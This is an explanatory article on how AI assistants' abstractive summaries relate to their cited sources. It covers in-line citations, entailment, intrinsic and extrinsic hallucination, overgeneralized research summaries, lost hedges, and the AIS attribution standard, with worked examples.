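# Grounding and attribution of abstractive summaries: uncited and partly supported claims

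## Abstractive summaries, claims and citations

An abstractive summary restates one or more source texts in new words. AI assistants and search engines now answer many questions with such summaries and link to web pages as evidence. Sometimes a linked page supports only part of the sentence it is cited for. In mid-2025, the Finnish public broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT whether Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, is a dictator. ChatGPT cited an article by the Yle reporter Janne Toivonen and replied that Toivonen "writes that since 2010, Orbán has systematically concentrated power", among other things by restricting media freedom and weakening the independence of the judiciary. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) prints this answer with the verdict of Yle's evaluator, who found nothing in the article about weakening the independence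 of the judiciary. The published verdict contains no objection to the rest of the sentence.

The judiciary claim may be true, but ChatGPT attributed it to Toivonen, who did not make it in that article. A reader who sees a named reporter and a working link has little reason to suspect that one item in the list came from somewhere else.

The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answer questions about the news.

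### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary copies passages from its source. The most familiar example is a page of search results, where each entry has a snippet of a web page and a link to it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) places search engines at one end of a scale and chatbots that answer without reliable citations at the other. Several ways of writing from sources fall between them, departing from the original wording to different degrees.

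It is hard to measure how far a summary departs from its source. Some researchers count the word sequences that the two share. Worledge and colleagues object that such counts do not capture how the texts relate in meaning. For example, "the court upheld the ban" and "the court never upheld the ban" share nearly all their words but contradict each other. Worledge and colleagues instead look at what the writer has done to the information, following a 1999 study by Jing and McKeown of how people write abstractive summaries. That study focused on two operations, rephrasing and leaving things out. A language model can do both, and it can also draw conclusions from the source or add material that the source does not contain.

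Abstractive summaries are attractive because they can merge several pages into one answer, drop what the reader did not ask about and adjust the language to the reader's level. People in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues found the more abstractive answers more useful, though slower to check. An extract can mislead only through what someone chose to copy, while an abstractive summary can also go beyond the source in any sentence it rephrases.

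### Claims and in-line citations

To check a summary against its source, one first has to divide it into claims. A claim is one statement about the world that a reader can check on its own, and a single sentence may contain several. In an example from *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot wrote that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a certain gene variant have documented disease from iron overload. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to split this sentence into one statement about men and one about women. A source with figures for men alone would support only the first statement.

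The Orbán sentence contains at least three claims: that he has concentrated power since 2010, that he restricted media freedom, and that he weakened the independence of the judiciary. The sentence fails when judged as a whole, though two of the three claims may pass when judged separately. Percentages of "unsupported" text therefore mean little unless the reader knows which unit the researchers counted.

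Splitting sentences is not an exact procedure either. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, kept to whole sentences because linguistics offers no clear definition of a claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did split. They studied the summaries that Google places above its search results, and had a language model break each one into claims. Two human annotators then checked a sample against four rules. A claim had to rest on the visible text of the Overview, state a single proposition, make sense by itself and concern the world rather than the source. (Under the last rule "Toivonen writes that" would drop out, and only the statements about Orbán would remain.)

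One Overview, a short notice on the 2026 NFL Draft, yielded 13 claims. Its text named four television channels, but the list of claims left out ESPN. Such omissions were the typical error. Across 100 Overviews, the annotators found 273 facts missing from the lists, while only 24 of the 1,379 claims broke a rule. Checking a summary claim by claim is therefore likely to overlook some of what it asserts.

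An in-line citation is a marker, usually a number or a link, placed directly after the words it covers. It points the reader to where the support should be. Other styles include a separate list of references, a source named in the sentence, and colours that connect the answer with passages in the source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that 62% of them use in-line citations. In-line citations let a reader check one claim without working through a whole bibliography.

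That advantage depends on knowing which words a citation marker covers, and often nobody can tell. Liu and colleagues point out that a marker after two statements may cover both or only the last. In their example, a sentence in an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope credited it with the first direct image of an exoplanet and with an image of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. The sentence ended with two markers. One cited a NASA page about the confirmation of an exoplanet, which did not support the sentence. The other cited a CNN page that supported the part about the Pillars. A reader who opened only the CNN page would find that support and might not check the rest of the sentence.

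Citation markers also differ in how precisely they locate the supporting text. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues chose Google's Gemini as the commercial system to test because it directed users to particular sentences, whereas Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat cited entire sources. A reader given only a link to a long page has to find the relevant line, and it is much harder to confirm that no such line exists.

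### How a system produces a cited answer

The usual design behind cited answers is retrieval-augmented generation. The system looks for relevant documents first and writes afterwards, with those documents at hand.

A system that summarizes search results first sends the user's question, or a reworked version of it, to a search engine. It then fetches the text of the results, splits it into short passages and ranks them by relevance to the question. Worledge and colleagues built such a system for their experiment. When a dataset did not already supply passages, they split the text of the top 50 Google results into passages of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant.

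Next, the system puts the question and the selected passages into the prompt, the language model's input text, with an instruction to answer only from these passages. The model then generates the answer. When a user pastes in a document and asks for a summary, the system skips the search, but the rest of the process is the same.

Schreieder and colleagues note that standard retrieval-augmented generation does not by itself connect the output to its sources, so developers have to add a mechanism for that. They can number the retrieved passages and have the model include the numbers in its answer, or they can search for matching passages after the answer is written. Worledge and colleagues used the second approach. They had GPT-4 write an answer made up largely of quotations, then rewrite it more freely. They then used another prompt to identify which quotations supported each new sentence.

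Google's AI Overviews are the same kind of system. Xu and colleagues describe a custom version of Gemini that works with Google's ranking systems and its database of facts, the Knowledge Graph. The design is meant to let readers trace every claim to a page that the system retrieved. Google argues that this makes Overviews less likely to invent information than a chatbot that relies on its training alone.

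A model instructed to stay within the retrieved passages can still draw on what it learned in training, and the basic procedure includes no step that checks the finished sentence against the passages. An extra detail may come from the training data, from a retrieved passage that the answer does not cite, or from no source at all, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Entailment and the five kinds of cited text

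To say precisely when a sentence goes beyond its source, researchers use the concept of entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. Take these two sentences:

- Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, is the largest moon in the solar system.
- Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon.

The upper sentence entails the lower one, since a moon larger than all others is also larger than Jupiter's other moons. The lower sentence doesn't entail the upper one, because Ganymede could be Jupiter's largest moon and still be smaller than a moon of Saturn. For a summary, the relevant question is whether the source entails the summary.

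Worledge and colleagues divide an answer into units, mostly sentences, and assign to each unit *u* a set *Q* of quotes from the cited sources. In their example, a sentence gives the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon and cites two quotes. It needs both, because one establishes that Ganymede is the largest moon and the other gives its diameter. An opening such as "Great question!" has no quotes and needs none. *Q* ⇒ *u* means that the quotes entail the unit. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that each entails the other, so they carry the same information.

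They use these two relations to define five kinds of cited text. The table shows an illustrative source sentence in all five forms. The sentence is based on facts about the Bob Marley Museum from The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. Each version is assumed to end with a link to the source.

| Kind of text | Relation to the cited quotes | The source sentence in this form |
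|---|---|---|
| Extract | The text is the quote itself | The Bob Marley Museum in Kingston opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of the singer's death. |
| Quotation | *Q* ⇔ *u*, with the source's exact words in quotation marks | According to the page, "the Bob Marley Museum in Kingston opened on 11 May 1986", which was "the fifth anniversary of the singer's death". |
| Paraphrase | *Q* ⇔ *u*, in new words | Kingston's Bob Marley Museum first opened its doors on 11 May 1986, five years to the day after the singer died. |
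| Entailed text | *Q* ⇒ *u*: no more information than the quotes, possibly less | The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986. |
| Abstractive text | *Q* entails the cited claims, but the sentence may contain others | The Bob Marley Museum, which occupies the singer's former home, opened in 1986. |

A paraphrase must keep all the information in the source and add none. Entailed text may leave information out, and it may also condense a piece of reasoning into its conclusion. "Bob Marley died on 11 May 1981" would qualify even though the source never mentions 1981, because a reader can subtract five from 1986, the year of the fifth anniversary of his death. That subtraction is unproblematic, but a chain of inferences across three pages is more questionable, and how much inference a citation may require of the reader is open to dispute.

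The last row of the table resembles the Orbán sentence. The addition is true, since Marley did live in the house that became the museum, but it does not follow from the source sentence. The five kinds describe how a text relates to the quotes it cites, not its truth or style. If the writer added a second link, to a page with the history of the house, the same words would count as entailed text.

The word "abstractive" has a narrower meaning here than in "abstractive summary". An abstractive summary is any summary written in new words, and a careful one contains only paraphrase and entailed text. In the narrower sense, text is abstractive when it goes beyond paraphrase and entailment, either through carelessness or because the writer adds something on purpose. According to Worledge and colleagues, most research on cited generation aims at entailed text. They suspect that deployed search assistants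 produce text somewhere around the entailed and abstractive kinds, but the companies do not publish how their systems work.

A summary can mislead even when its source entails every sentence. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes a ChatGPT answer on extreme weather in 2024, which stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 analysed events. The cited source contained both numbers, but it also made clear that only 29 of the events had enough data for a judgement, so the proper comparison was 25 out of 29. The answer added little or nothing to the source but misled by omitting this limitation. A test that checks only whether the source entails the sentence would probably miss the problem.

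### Missing, insufficient and non-existent sources

A claim in a cited answer can lack support because it has no citation or because its citation does not fully support it.

When asked how long Vladimir Putin has been president, Perplexity named five of his children without citing a source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* quotes an evaluator from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, who worried that readers would credit CBC with this information because links to CBC appeared later in the same answer. A page that supports an uncited claim may exist, and may even be linked elsewhere in the answer, but the reader has to find it.

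The Marley museum also provides a real example of insufficient citation. When someone asked Google what year Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview answered 1987 and offered three links. According to The Star, the links led to a Facebook page of Marley's daughter Cedella with photos but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The answer was wrong, though it looked well sourced. Another link might help here if a better page exists; otherwise the claim has to change.

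Whether a statement counts as uncited or partly supported can depend on whether one counts claims or sentences. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* has separate entries for key claims without a source and for sources that do not contain or support the claim. It lists the Orbán sentence under the first, even though the sentence links to Toivonen's article. This makes sense for the judiciary claim alone, because ChatGPT gave no source for it. The classification is less clear to a reader, who sees a citation in the sentence and assumes it covers the whole sentence. Definitions like that of Worledge and colleagues, which refer to "uncited claims" inside a cited sentence, have the same problem. It is clearer to reserve "uncited" for claims with no citation attached and to treat the Orbán sentence as partly supported by its source.

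A different failure is citing a source that does not exist. Gemini, for example, gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to articles that NRK had never published. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separate invented links from ordinary dead ones using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They call a dead link stale if the archive holds a copy of the page and hallucinated if it does not, so a dead link to a real page that the archive never captured is wrongly counted as hallucinated. Among ten models and research agents, all since superseded, between 3% and 13% of links were hallucinated by this definition, even though the systems could search the web.

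An answer whose links are all real can still contain unsupported claims. In early 2024, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 with web search invented no URLs, but nearly half of its answers to medical questions contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. It argues that the usual display of citations often establishes only that the source exists.

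That question is also the easiest to answer automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a tool for checking links, each model's share of failed links fell below 1%. Such a tool requests the page and checks the archive, but it does not compare the page with the sentence that cites it. The three links in the Marley answer led to real pages.

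## Faithfulness: what a summary may add to its source

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. If a newspaper gives the wrong date for a fire, a summary that repeats the date is faithful, and one that silently corrects it is not. Researchers call agreement with real-world facts factuality. Some papers use "faithfulness" and "factuality" interchangeably because they take the source as the standard of fact. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them.

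Unfaithful content is usually called hallucination. In work on summarization, the term generally covers everything that the source does not support, even if it is true, though outside research it suggests an invented falsehood.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) sorts hallucinations by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that the source does not contain and that a reader could not infer from it.

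Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the mayor at the time. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate". This hallucination is intrinsic because Khan, the office and the choice of a candidate all come from the article, but the system combined them wrongly. Another system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The name Nigel is extrinsic because it does not appear in the article, though UKIP does, as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to win over. A third system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but also an extrinsic hallucination, because the article does not give the year.

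Ji and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a summary that dated Ban Ki-moon's election to a second term as UN secretary-general to 2007, when the article gave the date as 21 June 2011. The paper counts the error as extrinsic because 2007 appears nowhere in the article, but under Ji and colleagues' definition it is intrinsic. The claim that Khan was a former mayor changes from intrinsic to extrinsic under their definition, since the article leaves open whether he had ever held the office. Rates of the two kinds are therefore comparable only between studies that define them the same way. The figures below use Maynez and colleagues' definitions.

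### The study of BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence summary written by the journalist. The dataset separates this sentence from the rest of the article, and a summarization system learns to produce it from the remaining text. The researchers drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, four by different systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in it as the same kind of hallucination.

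The table gives the results as percentages of each writer's 500 summaries. The last column shows summaries that contained a hallucination but were true.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
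| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| Transformer first trained on general text (BERT) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Every system hallucinated in more than 70% of its one-sentence summaries. By this measure, so did the journalists who wrote the reference summaries, although they had presumably invented nothing. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the article. That sentence often contains a full name, a title or a date that the rest of the article does not repeat, so the remaining text does not support it. Chen and colleagues checked the same 500 opening sentences and found an unsupported name in 35.9% of them and an unsupported number in 18.2%.

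These rates therefore partly reflect the dataset and do not carry over to summaries in general. XSum summaries also depart unusually far from the wording of their sources. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) found that, in samples of 50 news articles per dataset, 39% of the words in XSum's human summaries were new, compared with 17% in those from CNN and the Daily Mail.

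In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the four systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but their detailed figures count whole summaries rather than individual additions. About 6% of all machine summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were judged true, and about 10% of those from the BERT-based system. To be judged true, a summary needed evidence for everything in it and the agreement of all three annotators. A summary with the right year and an invented politician failed, so the share of wrong additions was probably lower than the share of wrong summaries.

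Counting additions individually gave a much more favourable result. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, another model with general pretraining. They checked each name, date and number separately and found 862 that the model had added from outside the article. Only about half of these (441) were true. The other 421 were false or had no evidence online to confirm them. The two studies used different models and counted different units, so the gap between their results does not measure progress.

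These systems are now outdated. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists several reasons why many consider summarization solved, including several studies in which summaries by large language models contained fewer hallucinations than the human reference summaries. That is easy to achieve on a dataset like XSum, where three quarters of the journalists' sentences contained hallucinations.

### Why systems learn to add

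The journalists' sentences were also the training material. During training, a system adjusts its parameters to make the journalist's sentence more probable, word by word, given the article. If the journalist wrote "the 2016 London mayoral election" above an article that never gives the year, training still makes the system more likely to produce "2016". After about 200,000 examples, the system has learned that summaries tend to contain first names, years and titles, and it supplies likely ones for new articles too. The training objective doesn't measure whether the article supports the summary, so a summary can contradict the article and still score well if it resembles what a journalist would write.

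Other datasets have the same defect. WikiBio uses the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography as a summary of the article's fact box. According to Ji and colleagues, 62% of those sentences contain information that the box lacks.

Cleaner data would not remove the problem entirely, because systems hallucinate even when their training pairs match closely. Ji and colleagues describe several other causes. In training, a system predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it continues from its own words, so one mistake can lead to more. Many systems also choose at random among the most likely next words, which makes the text more varied but less reliable. Finally, a pretrained model has facts stored in its parameters and may rely on them over the source text.

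Copying more from the source does not solve this either. In the BBC study, the network with a copying mechanism had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination but the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination. It took more of its words from the article but often combined them wrongly. General pretraining helped more. The BERT-based system wrote the most faithful summaries, and its additions were correct more often than those of the other systems.

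Current language models summarize well without training on a dataset like XSum, which uses the first sentence of a news article as the summary of the rest. Such training therefore probably explains little of what these models add to a source. Their stored knowledge is a more likely explanation, since they have much more of it than earlier models.

### The dispute over true additions

Maynez and colleagues would allow some additions, writing that hallucinations "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are factual". People who summarize a text draw on what they already know. A good match report reflects an understanding of the sport, and a summary for beginners has to explain things the original writer assumed readers knew. Cao and colleagues agree that a true addition can help the reader.

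On the strict view, a summary may contain only what its source supports. Ji and colleagues note that summarization researchers tolerate very few hallucinations, and that most are cautious even about extrinsic ones because they can't be verified from the source. The strict view still allows inference. If an article describes three fugitives without stating the number, a summary may say "three fugitives."

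Enforcing a strict standard can introduce new errors. Chen and colleagues built a system that replaced names and numbers missing from the article with others of the same type that appeared in it. Among 95 summaries that it changed, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but the share with intrinsic ones rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. One summary had given Helmut Kohl's age at his death as 87, which was correct but not in the article, and the system changed it to 39. Deleting the age would have met the strict standard and kept the summary true.

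Maynez and colleagues would accept the year 2016 in the summary of the Goldsmith article, because it is correct and tells a later reader which election the article was about. The strict rule excludes it. But the incorrect 2007 in the Ban Ki-moon summary looks just the same on the page. A reader can apply the strict rule with only the source, while applying the permissive one means looking up every addition. Cao and colleagues tried to automate this with a classifier that separates true names and numbers from false ones. It was right in 91% of cases, compared with 81% and 85% for two simpler methods.

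Additions are easiest to justify when they are common knowledge. One article in the study by Cao and colleagues referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary gave his full name and title, European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct and which few readers would object to. But Ji and colleagues give an example in which the source contains the words "Putin is president" and the summary calls him the U.S. president. Both summaries fill in an office that the source leaves incomplete, and a reader needs outside knowledge to tell that the first is right and the second is wrong. Most people would notice the error about Putin, but with a less famous official, the readers who most need the title are also the least likely to notice if it is wrong.

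The two positions differ less on medical summaries than they seem to. Suppose a patient's record lists a drug without the dose, and the summary adds the usual one. General medical knowledge can establish the usual dose but not what this patient takes, so the addition is unjustified even under the permissive view. The two views disagree only about background information, such as a note that the drug treats diabetes. Such a note may help a patient who reads the summary, and a separate source can support it.

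The risk in medical summarization is hard to quantify. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, discusses a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. Hallucination rates reported in this literature range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The strict view is the better default for a summary with citations. Readers use a citation to check the sentence against the source, and they can't check an addition from elsewhere that way, even when it is true. This adds little work for a writer who wants to include the year, because they can cite a page that contains it.

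### Hedges, scope and causes

A summary can also be unfaithful without adding a name, a date or any other new fact. Leaving out a detail usually weakens a claim, as when a summary gives only the year of the Marley museum's opening, but leaving out a restriction strengthens it. "Patients improved" is a stronger claim than "some patients improved", as "the drug works" is than "the drug may work". In both pairs, the shorter version does not follow from the longer one, even though its words all come from it.

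Paraphrasing can easily remove a hedge. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give an example from a radiology report, in which the radiologist gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for a wide space behind the breastbone. The language model Qwen3's paraphrase gave COPD as the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

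A summary makes a broader claim than its source when it drops the conditions of a study. One clinical trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

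Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that whether readers can recover what an AI summary leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. If a summary of a trial omits the dose, a link to the trial would let readers find it, but they would not know from the summary that anything was missing.

Changing a verb can turn a correlation into a cause. A study of women with a history of gestational diabetes concluded that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The original wording allows other explanations, such as women with healthier habits also differing in income or medical care. Such changes are hard to detect automatically. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes models that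 compare press releases with the abstracts of the papers they announce. The models performed worst on direct causal claims, particularly when the other text made only an indirect one.

### Overgeneralized summaries of research

Both the dulaglutide summary and the one about gestational diabetes come from the largest study of widened scope, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models, most of them of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. Two coders then looked in each abstract and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion:

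- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which reaches beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it contained a broad conclusion and the abstract did not. Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts that each newer model overgeneralized, first when simply asked for a summary and then when also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

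| Model (tested in March 2025) | Plain request | With accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The instruction made overgeneralization worse in every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Summaries by the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly in breadth from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

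The study did not examine whether the broader conclusions were justified. Some of them may have been, and an abstract can itself be too cautious or too bold. Under the study's criteria, even a very small change can count as an overgeneralization. One abstract stated that coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and a summary counted as an overgeneralization because it changed this to "does not significantly increase" them.

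Even so, tense affects how people read a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, past-tense versions scored about a third of a point lower than generics, and hedged versions scored almost as low. Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. A model that treats generics as strong evidence may also tend to write them, though ratings alone cannot establish that.

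### Lost hedges in newer models

Belem and colleagues tested newer models for a related fault, changing how certain a text sounds. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences with scientific findings or rewrite them as newspaper copy. They also asked the models to paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplify them for patients. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. Its judgments agreed with the average opinion of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

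The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences when they paraphrased them, and of up to 75% when they wrote for a newspaper. The rates for radiology were lower, at 12.5% to 38.3%. Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. However, about two thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the finding sound less certain.

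Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, including 500 academic abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This test is the closest to ordinary summarization, but its results are the least well established because nobody has checked the judge against human readers on whole documents.

The two studies lead to conflicting advice about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature. In their study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But in tests by Belem and colleagues, temperature 0 led to more changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies used different models and measured different faults, so neither a low nor a high temperature is a general remedy.

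Instructions worked better for Belem and colleagues than for Peters and Chin-Yee. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. In the newspaper task, the average share of sentences that differed in certainty from their source fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

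Nobody has established why models strengthen claims. Both teams suspect training on human ratings, since raters may prefer confident answers. Models may also have learned to overstate claims from science journalism, although they do the same in plain paraphrases. Belem and colleagues tested a third explanation, that a model strengthens claims it already treats as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

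## Attribution: the "according to the source" test

In its answer about Orbán, ChatGPT used "writes that" to attribute claims about certain events to Toivonen, so a reader knew exactly what to look for in his article. Most cited answers state their claims directly and give the source only as a link. A reader can check such a claim by adding "according to the source" to it. For example, if an answer cites a page for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum in 1986, the reader asks whether it would be right to say "According to this page, the museum opened in 1986".

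In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, mostly from Google, made this check into a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They wanted one measure for summaries, chatbot answers and descriptions of tables. Earlier studies had used different terms for similar things, and many had not published their instructions to annotators. The team revised the paper in 2022 and again for journal publication in 2023.

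### Four conditions

AIS applies to a sentence *s* in a context *c*. The context consists of the sentences that came before it and the time *t* at which someone interprets it. The sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions:

1. Along with the sentence, the system supplies *P*, one or more parts of a larger collection of documents. The collection might be Wikipedia, and *P* a single paragraph.
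2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. The sentence's explicature is a standalone proposition. The explicature, *E(c, s)*, is the sentence rewritten so that it no longer depends on the text before it. A standalone proposition is a statement that a reader can understand once the time *t* is known.
4. A generic hearer would affirm the statement "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*".

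An uncited claim is never attributable, even if a source for it exists, because the system has to supply *P*. Perplexity's list of Putin's children fails for this reason alone. Faithfulness is less demanding here, since it doesn't require a summary to point to any passage.

The generic hearer is an idealized reader. Real annotators differ in what they know and how strict they are, and Rashkin and colleagues treat their judgments as samples of what such a reader would conclude. The hearer has to affirm the statement "with a chosen level of confidence", and whoever applies the test chooses that level. The last condition resembles entailment but depends on a person's judgment, so people can disagree about whether it is met.

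### The George Harrison example

The main example is a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks for the title of his first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old" and supplies a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968.

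Nobody can check this reply on its own, because "he" could be anyone. Replacing "he" with the name isn't enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year of his life and the sentence doesn't specify which. The earlier part of the conversation supplies the time, so the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

The paragraph does not give his age at the time, but a reader can work out from the two dates that he had turned 25 that February. It is therefore reasonable to affirm the explicature with "According to this paragraph" in front of it, so the reply is attributable.

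The fragment "25 years old" would also pass, because in this conversation it has the same explicature. "It was 25" would fail, since "it" does not fit a person and the number could refer to anything. A closing question such as "Have you heard that album?" is easy to understand but cannot be attributable, because it is not a proposition. Rashkin and colleagues leave the treatment of questions to later work, but mention the option of judging only the surrounding statements.

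### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

The term explicature comes from linguistics, where it contrasts with implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, had annotators rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that each made sense alone and kept its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. In an article about Croatia at the football World Cup, "Their best result thus far" became "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup".

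About 30% of the sentences were clear without changes, and roughly 60% needed editing. About 10% depended so heavily on the surrounding text that the annotators could not rewrite them with small edits. These sentences came from Wikipedia, and news and literary texts proved much harder in a pilot study, which matters for a standard meant to cover news summaries.

Any context added to the explicature also needs support from the source. *LAQuer* (2025) tested methods for tracing single facts in a generated text to their source and found that they often failed to trace this added context. In one case, a model located source passages for several "issues" but none for the "Supreme Court", which the rewritten fact also mentioned.

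Philosophers of language disagree about the concept of explicature. *Exploding Explicatures* argues that the notion is ill-defined because three different definitions are in use and can give different results. AIS avoids part of this problem by adopting one definition, based on truth conditions. Even with that definition, annotators still have to agree on what a sentence means in its context.

### Hard cases

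In one difficult example, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* films, and the summary puts the whole trilogy at 558 minutes. AIS allows arithmetic, and the sum is correct. But a reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The source specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film, so the reader has to assume that the other two figures refer to the same edition. Rashkin and colleagues list the example as a challenge and give no verdict. Someone who knows the films would probably accept the total without noticing either assumption.

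Names cause similar trouble. A chatbot answered that John Mayer had created a certain charity. The sentence about the charity in its source called the founder only "mayer", though the next one mentioned "john mayer items" for auction. The annotators accepted the answer, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, did not, because there was some doubt about whether "mayer" was the same person. Another answer named Ann Veneman, while its source had only "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators rejected it. The majority may have decided these similar cases differently because the first source does contain the full name.

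The guidelines for annotators contain an even clearer example of how much depends on background knowledge. A summary of a rugby match between Saracens and Clermont mentions "the sarries pack", and the guidelines reject it partly because the article does not use that name. The explanation treats "the sarries" as the opposing team, but it is a common nickname for Saracens, and the article confirms that the Saracens pack contained five English-qualified forwards, as the summary stated. A rugby fan would therefore judge the claim to be supported.

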